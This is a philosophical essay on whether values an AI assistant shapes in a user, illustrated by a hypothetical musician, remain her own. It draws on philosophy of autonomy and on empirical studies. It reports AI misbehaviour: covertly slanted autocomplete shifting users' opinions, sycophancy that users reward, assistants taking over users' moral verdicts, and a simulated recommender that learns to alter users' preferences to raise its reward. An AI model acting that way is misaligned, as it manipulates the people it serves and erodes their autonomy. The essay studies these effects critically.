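Theories of idealised values work only if there is an answer to what a person would want on full reflection. David Velleman questioned whether there is one in a 1988 paper on Brandt. The same facts can be presented in words, figures or pictures, and each form can move a person differently. An assistant could give Mara a table of musicians' incomes or a film of a rehearsal going well. Both could be accurate and vivid, so Brandt's instruction to represent the facts vividly doesn't determine which to use.

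Joe Carlsmith raised a broader doubt about reflection in his 2021 essay *On the Limits of Idealized Values*. A person may end up with different values depending on the order in which she meets the arguments and on who guides her through them. For example, Lara and Deckers describe an early teaching program about Dax Cowart, who was badly burned in an accident and demanded that his doctors stop treating him. Students watched interviews with Cowart, his mother, his doctor and his lawyer, and the program periodically asked them whether his wish should prevail. A student who began with Cowart might settle on a different answer from one who began with his mother, even if both eventually watched all the interviews.

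Effects of this kind may fade as a person hears more, but they will last if her early conclusions change how she interprets what she hears later. Mara learned to look for vanity before she learned much else about ambition, so she listened for it in later stories about performers. If the assistant had first taught her to notice what absorbs people in their work, she might have become suspicious of comfort instead.

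Carlsmith thinks that when different routes of reflection diverge, a person's present values may not determine which one she should trust. In that case she has to decide what to become, because there is no answer to discover. Yudkowsky had foreseen that extrapolations might diverge, and he wanted his AI to act only where people's wishes agreed.

Full information may also be more than one mind can hold. David Sobel argued in 1994 that someone comparing ways of life must know what each is like from the inside, and that no one person could know them all. His example is Amish life, part of which may be not knowing what other lives are available. A woman who already knows those other lives cannot experience Amish life that way. If she forgot them in order to experience it, she could not compare them at the time, and regaining her memories would change how Amish life seemed to her. Connie Rosati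 added in 1995 that what a fact means to a person depends on her character. A person who became able to appreciate every possible life would have changed so much that her original self might have no reason to accept her advice.

A defender of AI help can give up the idea of one final, fully informed self and still recognise improvements. Lonnie should not drink the milk, whatever else he would want on reflection. If every honest way of reflecting led Mara back to wanting some music in her life, that would be strong evidence that the desire is hers. But if half led to the orchestra and half to the quiet evenings, an assistant that guided her through one of them had a large part in choosing her life. The case for AI help is therefore much stronger for correcting factual errors than for choosing between ways of living.

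### Mara asks to be changed

In version C, Mara asked at 25 to be changed in this way. People have asked priests, doctors and hypnotists for such changes for centuries, and Mele's account exempts changes that a person arranges for herself. But a request covers only the changes that the person asked for.

Jon Elster studied the most binding requests of this kind in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas until they had passed the island. For Elster, binding oneself means acting now to make it more likely that one will carry out a particular decision later, usually by setting up something outside one's own mind, such as the ropes.

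Ulysses's decision to overrule his later self is easy to accept because he knew what the song would do, and once its effect ended he could say whether he was glad to have been tied up. Mara's change doesn't wear off, so when she reviews it at 35, it has already shaped her judgment. Her gratitude therefore proves as little as that of a daughter whose parents raised her to be grateful.

Ulysses also used the ropes to protect his existing aims, while Mara wanted to get rid of hers. Derek Parfit described a young Russian nobleman whose case lies between the two. The nobleman is a socialist who expects to inherit land and plans to give it to the peasants. He fears that he will grow selfish, so he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke. He then makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he begs her to. When he does beg her in middle age, she has to refuse him out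 of loyalty to the young man he was.

An assistant in version C could face a similar choice if Mara found at 29 that she missed playing and wanted to go on tour. It could fairly remind her that at 25 she had asked for help to stop wanting this. But it would be wrong to work against her new wish because of the old request, just as it would have been wrong for Ulysses' crew to keep him tied up after the ship had passed the island.

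Consent also requires some idea of what one is agreeing to. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they could not learn any other way and change what they care about. Her main example is having a first child. A woman cannot know beforehand what it will be like to love that child, and afterwards she will judge the decision by what she cares about as a mother. So she can't decide in the usual way, by asking how much she would value each outcome. Paul suggests she can instead ask whether she wants to discover what that life is like and who she would become.

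This would have been a good reason for Mara to try a quiet life, but not to keep the same request in force for ten years, because after two or three she would have known what it was like. Paul's argument also doesn't show that Mara consented blindly. People agree to operations without knowing how the recovery will feel, and former musicians could have told her a good deal about what to expect.

Callard's idea that people can act on reasons they only partly understand gives the request more weight. She calls such people aspirants, and they need teachers but must do the learning themselves. Lang quotes her remark that a mentor cannot "implant a love of music". If Mara spent free weekends trying out a quieter life, found some of them dull, argued with the assistant about it and gradually saw what was good in the others, she did the learning. If she asked for a result and waited, version C is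 more like going to a hypnotist. She authorised the change in both cases, but in the second she had little chance to find out that she had been wrong to want it.

Someone also has to interpret the request. Suppose Mara said, "I'm miserable about music, and I want that to change." The assistant could have helped her to want less, to perform without dread or to find a kinder orchestra. Each is a reasonable reading, and the assistant's choice among them may have affected where she ended up more than the fact that she asked. She would have kept more of that choice for herself if she had written down what would count as success, what she did not want to lose and when to stop.

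Consent on such terms no longer applies once the terms have been met. If Mara sleeps well and no longer dreads auditions by 27, the assistant has done what she asked, and her request does not cover eight more years of drifting away from music. Those years need a separate defence, as they would in version A or B. If she had clearly asked for the quiet life itself, her request would cover more of what happened, but not the loss of her friends or a growing contempt for people who perform.

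Lang sees two further limits on such consent. A personalised adviser develops differently with each user, so it is hard to tell any user in advance how it will influence her. He also argues that nobody can coherently use a personalised adviser to submit to a dictator that disregards her perspective, and compares this with John Stuart Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery. On this view, Mara could ask the assistant to change her, but she could not coherently ask it to disregard what she thought of the change.

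### Which Mara should the adviser follow?

An adviser that helps people live by their own values has to know which values those are, and people change. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem. The adviser can "drop anchor" by holding the user to the values she began with, or "chase the horizon" by adjusting to whatever she now wants to become.

The adviser he imagines keeps two models of each user, one of the person she is and one of the person she hopes to be. Its advice aims to close the gap between them. A user whose second model is a strict vegetarian might ask whether to eat the meat that a generous host has offered her, and the adviser would remind her of her ideal. She might reply that this isn't who she wants to be. There are then three possibilities:

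- The models were wrong about her from the start.
- She has really changed her values.
- She still holds the old values, and is denying it because they are hard to live by.

Lang thinks it is fairly easy to tell a mistaken model of what a user cares about from a real change in the user, if the user is sincere and knows herself. Saying that she *never* cared about something suggests that the model was wrong, while saying that she *no longer* cares suggests that she has changed. An excuse is much harder to detect, because it can sound exactly like a change of heart. A man who gives up the belief that he should donate most of his income may have found a flaw in it or may just want to keep the money.

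Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user owe each other reasons. The adviser asks the user what she felt when it gave its advice, why the old value now seems wrong and whether she has faced similar costs before. Feeling that she has betrayed herself suggests weakness, while finding that the old ideal now feels foreign suggests a real change. The adviser can't veto anything, but it doesn't update its models until she has supported the new claim. It asks for more support when a change is sudden, large and poorly motivated, and it waits when the evidence doesn't favor either interpretation.

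This would protect Mara if she announced after a failed audition that music had never meant anything to her, because the adviser would have good grounds to question it. It offers less protection against gradual change, which is how she actually changed. Lang notes that values can shift so gradually that nobody notices, yet his burden of proof falls most heavily on abrupt changes. In ten years Mara may never have said anything surprising enough to be challenged. By 35, music had also come to feel foreign to her, which Lang's adviser would count as evidence that the change was real. An adviser could correct for this by comparing her with who she was five years earlier as well as last month. It would still have to decide whether the difference was growth, and if it was, Mara would find it tiresome to keep justifying it.

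The adviser also needs some theory of how values properly change. Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, argues that users can't personalise that theory, because they might then revise the standard by which the adviser accepted the revision. So designers have to choose the theory, and Lang suggests that they might disclose their choice, for example by advertising his own design as a "Callardian" adviser.

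### Queloz's objection about power

The philosopher Matthieu Queloz doubts that an adviser can follow anyone's values by extending a pattern. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* contrasts questions of value with questions such as geography. Truths about where cities lie all fit together, so everyone should believe the same things about them. Truths about what to do are less systematic, which leaves more for each person to settle. A model that tries to predict what Mara will decide therefore treats her decision as a fact when it is still up to her. Queloz (2025) extends this argument to general-purpose moral advisers as well as personalised ones. Lang agrees that the decision must stay with the user, and thinks co-reasoning leaves it there.

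Queloz's more serious objection concerns power. *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), his commentary on Lang, applies the liberalism of fear, the political philosopher Judith Shklar's view that a liberal society should put preventing the worst abuses ahead of achieving the greatest good. Queloz fears that someone will use these advisers to manipulate people who have less power. Exchanging reasons does not make the user and the adviser equals. In a dispute about what a user really values, the adviser can reply that she felt differently on 132 earlier occasions and that today's opinion is an outlier. The adviser may be wrong, but few people could keep disagreeing with it when it remembers so much.

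Lang replies that people should find strong evidence hard to resist. If thirty close friends and relatives all remembered a person feeling differently, or if she found the same in her own diary, she would be right to doubt her current opinion. He also argues that third parties cannot influence a properly personalised adviser, because after the initial design it takes information only from its user. He concedes that verifying whether a company has built an adviser this way is a separate and difficult problem.

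The comparison with the thirty friends works only if the adviser's evidence is as independent as theirs. The friends saw her in different places and do not all want the same thing from her. The 132 occasions are all conversations with the adviser, which asked the questions and chose these occasions out of thousands. Her diary would be better evidence, unless she had written it with the adviser's help. Even if the record is right about the past, it may not settle what she feels now, since Mara at 28 could have felt something 132 times and then changed her mind for a good reason.

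Restricting the adviser to what its user tells it would prevent version A but not version B, in which only Mara's own ratings steered the assistant. An adviser that takes input only from its user can still change that user in ways nobody chose. Lang expects many users' aims to take them out into the world, where other people will influence them. This is probably true of a man who wants to be a more attentive father, but a woman who wants a quiet life in the adviser's company has less reason to go out.

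Queloz proposes three political constraints: preventing domination should come first, the public should be able to contest the norms advisers operate on, and designers should recognise that some civic burdens cannot be turned into personal projects. Lang accepts the first and supports the second, though he is unsure how much democratic control Queloz has in mind. He rejects building the third into a personalised adviser, because an adviser that pushed political aims on its user would no longer work from her values. He adds that a user who cares about politics could use co-reasoning to understand it better.

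Version C illustrates Queloz's concern. Mara blamed her misery on her ambition, but the cause may have been low pay, unsafe late journeys and a conductor who humiliated players. If so, an assistant that helped her to want less would have treated a bad workplace as a flaw in her character. Elster would see a preference adapting to poor conditions, this time at her own request. She might still have been right to leave. But if every young player in the orchestra got the same help with the same problem from an assistant, nobody would be left to complain about the conductor.

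## What experiments show about AI changing people's views and values

Mara may never have noticed that her standards were changing. That makes no difference on Frankfurt's account, but on the historical accounts it may determine whether her preference for a quiet life is her own. The dispute matters in practice only if AI systems do change people without their noticing, which experiments can test. So far, researchers have tested this mostly on small things, such as how people classify a picture or what they think of social media.

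In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) sort preferences into four layers: short-term wants, such as wanting to rest this evening; goals that serve some further outcome, such as booking a practice room before an audition; long-term commitments and ideas of who one is; and abstract values, such as security and achievement. Mara's preferences changed in all four. She wants rest more often, has stopped planning auditions, no longer thinks of herself as a performer, and ranks calm above achievement. A belief about a medical image or an opinion about social media doesn't fit neatly into any of these layers, so evidence that AI can change such beliefs and opinions is at most a clue to how it might change preferences like Mara's.

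### Errors that outlast the help

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, ran three experiments to test whether people pick up an AI system's mistakes. Participants classified cases in a simulated medical diagnosis, either alone or with recommendations from a biased AI system. Those who had the AI's help then did the task without it, and they made the same errors the AI had made.

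They could have avoided this. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a 2026 paper that builds on the experiments, points out that the task had clear criteria, people could do it well without help, and the AI's errors were easy to notice. The paper also describes a case study by Kwong and colleagues, in which clinicians who repeatedly saw an AI model's predictions unintentionally changed how they made decisions, apparently because they had guessed the model's criteria and begun to use them.

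*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports a similar result with faces. Participants judged whether sets of 12 faces were more sad or more happy. They began with a small bias, giving one of the two answers 52 per cent of the time, and lost it over 150 trials. On 300 further trials, they answered, saw a biased algorithm's answer, and could then change their own. They changed about a third of their answers when the algorithm disagreed and almost none when it agreed. Working with the algorithm made their own judgements more biased.

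These are changes in how people judge facts, and they can happen without any change in values. They still bear on Mara, because a standard of judgement is partly a way of sorting cases. She learned to sort ambitions into those that seek applause and those that don't, and if she learned to sort some of them wrongly, she would not necessarily correct this after a weekend away from the assistant. The comparison is limited, because the experimenters knew the right diagnosis and could count errors, whereas there are no known correct answers to check her sorting against.

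The benefits of AI help don't always last as well as its errors did here. Buijsman and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Darvishi and colleagues in which students reviewed one another's work. With AI prompts, the students gave concrete and relevant suggestions. When the researchers removed the prompts, the students wrote shorter and more generic comments. The tasks were too different to show that bad habits generally outlast good ones. But the experiment is a reason not to assume that Mara's skill in weighing reasons is now entirely her own.

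### Opinions on public questions

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 American adults to reply to a post about whether social media is good for society, on a page that looked like Reddit. A control group of 507 wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and they could accept its suggestions word by word or ignore them. The assistant ran on GPT-3, a language model now several generations old. For one group, hidden instructions made it argue that social media is good for society, and for the other, that it is bad.

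A separate group of 500 people then judged the opinion in each sentence. Participants whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that it is good, and those whose assistant was critical were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Accepting suggestions to save typing seems unlikely to explain the whole effect, because participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion and took only 11.5 per cent entirely from the assistant. People who spent four to six minutes on their posts also leaned towards the assistant's view, though less than those who hurried.

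Jakesch and colleagues then asked everyone whether social media is good for society. In the control group 35 per cent said yes, compared with 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant. On the full scale of answers, the favourable assistant moved opinion by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. With a shift of 0.22, a randomly chosen person from the favourable group would have a more positive opinion than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if the assistant had no effect. That is a small effect, but the task took about six minutes on average.

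How the assistant did this is uncertain. It may have supplied arguments people had not thought of, or people may have deferred to it, since most considered it knowledgeable even when it contradicted them. They may also have inferred their opinion from what they had just written, as psychologists think people sometimes do when they have no firm view. Jakesch and colleagues doubted that new arguments fully explain the effect, because people's posts favored the assistant's view from the first sentence rather than shifting gradually as arguments accumulated.

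In March 2026 Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Mor Naaman, who had worked on the 2023 study, published experiments on more contentious questions. These included whether schools should use standardised tests, whether the death penalty should be illegal and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants again wrote with biased suggestions, and their attitudes moved towards the AI's position. In PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, Williams-Ceci says the team studied autocomplete partly because people already see such suggestions in Gmail, Google Docs and social media.

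An opinion about the death penalty is closer to a person's values than an opinion about social media, because it depends partly on what they think about punishment and mercy. But the opinion can change while the values stay the same. Someone who cares equally about mercy and public safety might turn against the death penalty because they now doubt that it deters anyone. To find out whether the person's values had changed, researchers would have to see whether they also became more merciful about other things, such as prison sentences or a colleague's mistake.

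### Noticing and being warned

Most participants in the 2023 study did not notice the assistant's slant. Among those it agreed with, 10 per cent thought its suggestions were unbalanced. The figure was 30 per cent among those it disagreed with, but more than half of that group still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. About 20 per cent of those who disagreed with the assistant believed it had affected their argument, compared with 34 per cent of those who agreed with it.

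Participants' memories may have changed too. Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end to ask participants what they had thought before the writing task, because stating an opinion beforehand can commit a person to it. The assistants influenced these answers too, by 14 per cent of a standard deviation, so some people seem to have misremembered their earlier opinion, presumably as closer to their new one. Someone whose memory of her old view shifts along with the view will underestimate how much she has changed. This is another reason for Mara's friend to rely on diaries and letters from the time.

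Naaman told Scientific American that in the later experiments his team warned people, before or after they wrote, that the AI was biased, and "nothing helped". The Transmitter reports that most participants described the AI's suggestions as reasonable and balanced. By contrast, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* found that a warning did help.

The two results are compatible. The diagnostic task has clear criteria, so a warning gives people a reason to apply them to each case themselves. Someone writing about the death penalty who hears that her assistant is biased still has to work out which of her thoughts came from it and how much weight they deserve, and she may decide that the suggestions were right even though they were biased.

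That last possibility makes the failed debriefing hard to interpret. Participants who kept their new opinions after learning about the bias may have been unable to shake an influence they now disapproved of, or they may have found the arguments good. These cases differ on the historical accounts, but they look the same in an attitude survey. Researchers could learn more by asking people to list their reasons before and after the debriefing and checking whether anyone withdrew a reason but kept the opinion.

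### Value judgements handed to an assistant

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during a week in December 2025. Unlike in a laboratory study, researchers did not choose the topic or the slant. They wanted to know how often a conversation could lead a user to form false beliefs, make inauthentic value judgements, or act in ways that do not fit her values. By values they meant deep principles that guide a person across many situations, not passing preferences.

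Anthropic illustrates the second kind of harm with someone deciding whether to leave a job. After talking to an AI, she begins to prioritise titles or pay over the creative fulfilment she really values. Mara's case is similar, except that rest displaced her creative life.

Sharma and colleagues could not directly measure whether AI had changed users' authentic values, because a transcript rarely reveals what those values are. Instead, they measured how far users left value judgements to the assistant, which could allow its values to replace theirs. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on a four-level scale. The frequencies below are approximate and come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

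| Rating | What happens in the conversation | How often |
|---|---|---|
| None | The assistant helps the user clarify her own values and offers several perspectives | Nearly all conversations |
| Mild | She sometimes asks for its opinion on values but keeps the final say | 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | She regularly asks it for verdicts, such as whether she is a good person | 1 in 210 |
| Severe | She systematically leaves moral judgement to it | 1 in 2,100 |

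Almost all the users in the moderate and severe conversations asked the assistant for a verdict, often on whether they had behaved wrongly or whether a partner was treating them badly, and few argued with the answer. The assistant most often responded by judging someone's character, for example by calling a partner "toxic". About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software.

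The ratings are rough. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95 per cent fell within one level of a human rater's, but on a four-level scale a one-level error can turn a mild case into a moderate one. Two of the study's four authors, Sharma and McCain, were at Anthropic, and an Anthropic model did the rating. The team has published its prompts so that others can repeat the study on other companies' assistants, whose rates may be quite different.

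Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have acted on false beliefs, and in 0.018 per cent, users had taken actions that did not fit their values. Many in the second group had sent a partner or relative a message the assistant wrote, and regretted it. Some said things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no case in this sample where a user's value judgements had clearly become distorted.

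They warn against taking this as good news, because their method detects such a change only if the user recognises it and says so in the same conversation. A person whose standards have changed along with her judgements would see nothing to regret, so Mara would never appear in the count. Her conversations might even be rated "none", since that description fits an assistant that helps someone to clarify what she wants and weigh reasons. The study is good at finding people who hand their judgement over, but it was not designed to find people whose judgement an assistant has gradually trained. It examined conversations one at a time, so it could not track anyone over months.

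### What users reward and what systems learn

In version B, Mara's high ratings on tired evenings steered the assistant. Sharma and colleagues have some evidence on how people rate conversations of this kind. They studied more than 500,000 conversations that users marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs up than average, whether the potential harm concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions.

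The pattern reversed, with ratings below average, when there were signs that a user's value judgements or actions had actually gone against her values. (This second sample did include such signs for value judgements.) The lower ratings make sense because the signs often included regret. But users who had come to believe something false still gave high ratings. So ratings are fairly good at capturing regret, which Mara doesn't have, but poor at capturing influence that the user never recognises.

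People who rate conversations are not typical users, and they were rating a whole conversation, not choosing between two answers to the same question. They may also have liked something else about these conversations, such as getting a definite answer. The share of conversations with potential for harm rose over the period, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the assistant, the users or the kind of conversation people rate had changed.

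Developers can use ratings to train a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer and whose predictions then guide an assistant's training. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited the assistant to take over a user's judgement, generated up to 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select the best. The assistant took over the user's judgement in the selected answers about as often as in answers picked at random. In this test, the preference model did little to discourage the assistant from making people's decisions for them, but it did not encourage this either, as raw thumbs-up ratings might have.

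Flattery gives people another reason to reward an assistant that influences them. In experiments that The Transmitter describes, participants trusted sycophantic answers more, were more likely to come back for them, and often called the AI "objective" or "fair" when it was only repeating their own views. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues in which people who discussed a real quarrel with a flattering AI became less willing to repair the relationship. This change in what people intend to do about another person is closer to Mara's case than a change in their opinion of social media.

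An AI system can also learn to change its users' preferences because doing so increases its reward. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) built a simple simulation of media recommendation using Q-learning, a standard method by which a program tries out actions and learns which bring the most reward in the long run. Such a program can get reward by recommending what a user already likes, or by first changing what she likes and then satisfying the new taste. The program in the simulation learned to make recommendations that changed its simulated users' preferences.

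Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated their users and had to assume that recommendations change what people like, so their results don't show whether real people's tastes shift this way, or how fast. The simulation does show that a company could end up with an assistant like the one in version A just by setting a target for long-run use, without anyone planning to change its customers. It is less like version B, where Mara's assistant only gave her more of what she had rated highly and was not learning which changes in her would benefit the company.

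### Ten years, core values and human advisers

Some researchers have followed people for longer than a single session. Sharma and colleagues mention two randomised trials of sustained use, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, both from 2025. Neither found lasting benefits for well-being, though according to the second paper's title, people "readily follow personal advice from AI". But people can follow advice without changing their values, and a trial of well-being could miss a change in values, particularly one that left people as content as Mara. The trial of career conversations that Nepal and colleagues re-examined followed up with participants after a month, but it measured their commitment to a career, not the values behind it.

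None of these studies tracked anyone's core values over years. None compared an AI with a human adviser who said the same things for the same length of time, so they cannot settle whether people are right to react differently to versions B and D. They do show that brief contact with a slanted system can change people's judgements and opinions, often without their noticing. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, the change persisted after the contact ended.

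The effect of six minutes with an AI assistant is a poor guide to the effect of ten years of evenings with one. The short-term effect may fade within days. Kanwal and Tran point out that people often form a preference only when asked for it, so an opinion survey straight after a writing task may pick up arguments that are fresh in the mind and will soon be forgotten. Repeated influence may also level off as people get used to an assistant's habits and discount them. Or it could grow, because people act on their preferences and the results can strengthen those preferences. For example, a musician who skips practice for a month plays worse, enjoys playing less, and then has better reasons to skip it.

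Mara might also have changed without AI. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that as people get older, they tend to care more about emotional stability and close relationships and less about novelty and other people's approval. Plenty of ambitious musicians of 25 want a quieter life at 35. To measure how much an assistant contributed, researchers would need a comparison group that started with the same ambitions and didn't use AI, but hardly anyone would avoid AI completely for ten years.

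A smaller trial would be more practical. With its users' consent, a company could randomly vary one habit of its assistant for a year, such as how often it mentions ways of life unlike the user's own. Researchers would measure users' values beforehand, to avoid relying on memory, and later ask both the users and their friends what had changed. In another group, human advisers could send the assistant's replies under their own names, with participants agreeing in advance that they might not know who was writing. At the end, the researchers could withdraw the adviser for a few months, much as Vicente and Matute did for a single task, and see which changes remained.

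## Is there a line between manipulation and ordinary upbringing?

An experiment could show that an assistant changed Mara's values without settling whether the new values are hers. People who doubt that they are hers usually think her case is more like manipulation than like growing up. Derk Pereboom, a philosopher at Cornell University, has argued since 1995 that no difference between the two matters for moral responsibility. He is arguing against compatibilism, the view that prior causes do not rule out freedom or responsibility. If he is right, and his reasoning also applies to values, Mara's friend has no basis for drawing a line between manipulation and growing up.

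### Pereboom's four cases

In each of Pereboom's cases, Professor Plum kills Ms. White for selfish reasons and meets the main conditions that compatibilists have proposed for acting freely. Caruso (2014) sets out these conditions in a summary of Pereboom's book *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*. Selfishness is in character for Plum, and he could have resisted the desire to kill. He wants that desire to move him, as Frankfurt's account requires. He weighs reasons, and would have held back if he had expected worse consequences for himself. He can also restrain himself for moral reasons, and often does when he has little to gain. The cases differ only in what causes him to reason as he does.

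1. Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain with a radio-like device. Just before he starts thinking about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, knowing that he will then decide to kill her. He would not have done so otherwise.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, so that in these circumstances he would decide to kill White.
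3. Plum's community trained him to reason this way before he was old enough to prevent or change the training.
4. Plum had a normal upbringing, but in a universe where the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including his decision.

Pereboom expects people to agree that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. By "responsible" he means deserving blame simply for knowingly doing wrong, whether or not the blame would do any good. He then compares each case with the next. The intervention comes a few seconds before the murder in Case 1 and forty years before it in Case 2, and it would be odd if the longer gap made Plum blameworthy. Pereboom finds nothing in the community's training that could make Plum responsible in Case 3 if he was not responsible in Case 2.

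Nobody directs Plum in Case 4, which looks like an important difference. Pereboom replies by replacing the neuroscientists with a machine that came together by chance and does the same things to Plum's brain. Plum still doesn't seem responsible, so the neuroscientists' involvement can't have been what excused him. Pereboom concludes that Plum is not responsible in any of the cases, because causes beyond his control settled his decision in each.

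### A life planned before birth

Alfred Mele's zygote argument needs no device and no programming of a child. A goddess, Diana, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the complete state of her universe and its laws, which fix everything that happens, so she can work out exactly which fertilised egg to create in a woman called Mary. The egg becomes Ernie, a man with excellent self-control. Thirty years later he thinks carefully, judges that a certain action is best, and by doing it brings about Diana's event. Mele's argument has three steps:

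1. Because of the way Diana produced his zygote, Ernie does not act freely and is not morally responsible for anything he does.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between the way Ernie's zygote came to exist and the way any normal human zygote comes to exist in a universe like his.
3. So nobody in such a universe acts freely or is morally responsible.

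Mele is undecided about compatibilism, so he does not commit himself to the conclusion. His argument is awkward for historical accounts, including his own, because Diana, like the god who made Suzie Instant, did not bypass anyone's capacities.

Kristin Mickelson doubts that Ernie is unfree because of the laws of his universe. Her paper *The Zygote Argument is invalid* (2015) recounts that after she commented on the argument in 2012, Mele stopped concluding that determinism destroys free will and concluded only that the two never occur together, which is a weaker claim. Mickelson suggests that the better explanation may be that Ernie did not create himself, which would be just as true in a universe with some chance. His problem would then be the same one Noggle found in childhood, and the goddess only makes it easier to notice.

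### Two ways to resist, and what they cost

Compatibilists can say that a manipulated person differs in some important way from an ordinary one, or they can deny that manipulation of this kind makes a person unfree. The philosopher Michael McKenna calls these the soft-line and hard-line replies.

Soft-line replies let people keep their first reaction to the neuroscientists. In Pereboom's 2001 version of Case 1, the neuroscientists produced Plum's mental states from moment to moment. Demetriou (2010), in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*, was among those who objected that a man under such control is hardly acting at all. Pereboom rewrote the case so that the neuroscientists press a button just once. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, he compares the effect to that of bad news or a disgusting smell, which can make people behave worse without stopping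 them from acting for themselves. Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, still maintains that a directly manipulated person's behavior is not an exercise of his agency.

More recently, Turyn (2026) argued in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument* that manipulation differs from ordinary life because it masks a person's ability to choose. A glass packed in styrofoam is still fragile, but the packing masks its fragility, so the glass does not break when someone drops it. Similarly, a swimmer carried by a current along the very route she would have swum can still swim, but her arrival owes less to her swimming than it seems to. The neuroscientists' button likewise reduces the part that Plum's own ability to choose plays in his choice. Nothing interferes in this way in an ordinary life, even one in which prior causes settle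 everything.

McKenna warns in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument* that soft-line replies tend to work only temporarily, because an opponent can alter the story until the difference they rely on disappears. Turyn thinks his reply survives such alterations, but it has another problem. On his view, the Plum whom neuroscientists programmed at birth is responsible, because nothing interferes with his abilities when he uses them. This puts the programming on the same side of the line as ordinary upbringing, with the button on the other side. That is little help to Mara's friend. An assistant talking her round on a tired evening might count as masking her abilities, but when she reasons by herself on her weekend away, she is using the abilities she now has.

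The hard-line reply, which Frankfurt gave, draws no line between manipulation and ordinary upbringing. McKenna's more cautious version takes Pereboom's cases in reverse, starting with the Plum of Case 4, a full human being who can feel remorse, pride and gratitude. We can't assume at the outset that he is responsible or that he isn't, since that is what the argument is about. If no relevant difference separates neighbouring cases, the same uncertainty carries back to the Plum whom neuroscientists manipulate by pressing a button. McKenna concludes only that it is not clear that this Plum isn't responsible.

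McKenna gives the example of a woman whose parent died slowly during her childhood, under an early and brutal form of chemotherapy. She grew up believing that nobody should squander life. She didn't choose the experience and could not resist its effect, yet she regards it as a source of her freedom, and most people would agree with her. McKenna considers this a real case of "manipulation" without a manipulator.

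Pereboom replies that someone who is honestly undecided about Case 4 should be willing to learn from Case 1, where the answer seems clearer. McKenna grants that this gives the undecided person some reason to doubt Plum's freedom, but thinks the woman's case provides a reason on the other side. Pereboom admits that his view conflicts with most people's reaction to her, though he can still admire what she made of her life. McKenna therefore has to accept that a man may deserve blame for a murder that neuroscientists arranged, and Pereboom that the woman deserves no credit for living by what she learned, though most people would reject both verdicts.

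### The same steps for Mara's values

These arguments concern responsibility, but a similar series of cases can test whether a value is a person's own. It starts with the secretly tuned assistant of version A, continues with the unplanned drift of version B and the human mentor of version D, and ends with an ordinary childhood. In that last case, parents and teachers give a girl a love of music before she can judge whether music is worth loving.

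If the conversations in versions A and B were identical, only the company's aims would differ. The mentor in version D was talking to an adult who, unlike a small child, could answer back. So if either Mara or the child has less say in what she comes to value, it is the child.

Anyone who finds no relevant difference at these steps has to judge all four cases alike. Either the quiet life in version A is Mara's own and the love of music is the girl's own, or neither is.

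Some philosophers accept the first of these results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, incompatibilists about autonomy think that a person fails to govern herself whenever causes beyond her control fix her motives, and that mind control merely draws attention to this. Their view is consistent, but it doesn't help Mara's friend, who wants to say that the assistant took away something that was hers. It counts against her ambition at 25 as much as against her contentment at 35.

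He would do better to reply that Pereboom's argument fails if neighbouring cases have even small relevant differences, because these can add up. Authenticity could then fade over the series without vanishing at any one step. But he would still have to say which differences count, and four candidates are worth testing.

| Candidate | Version A | Version B | Version D | Ordinary childhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
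| Someone intends the change | The company intends longer use, not a quieter life | No | Perhaps | Yes, for many values |
| One party controls many influences at once | The conversations only | The conversations only | The conversations only | Yes, in the early years |
| Someone can predict the result | For the average user | Possibly, if the company looks | Roughly | Roughly |
| The same influence reaches millions | Yes | Partly, since each assistant adapts to its user | No | Not from one family |

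An ordinary childhood is more suspect than version A if we judge by intention and control. Parents mean to shape their daughter's values, and for some years they decide what she eats, whom she meets and which stories she hears. So neither intention nor control can by itself separate manipulation from upbringing.

### Does it matter whether anyone intended it?

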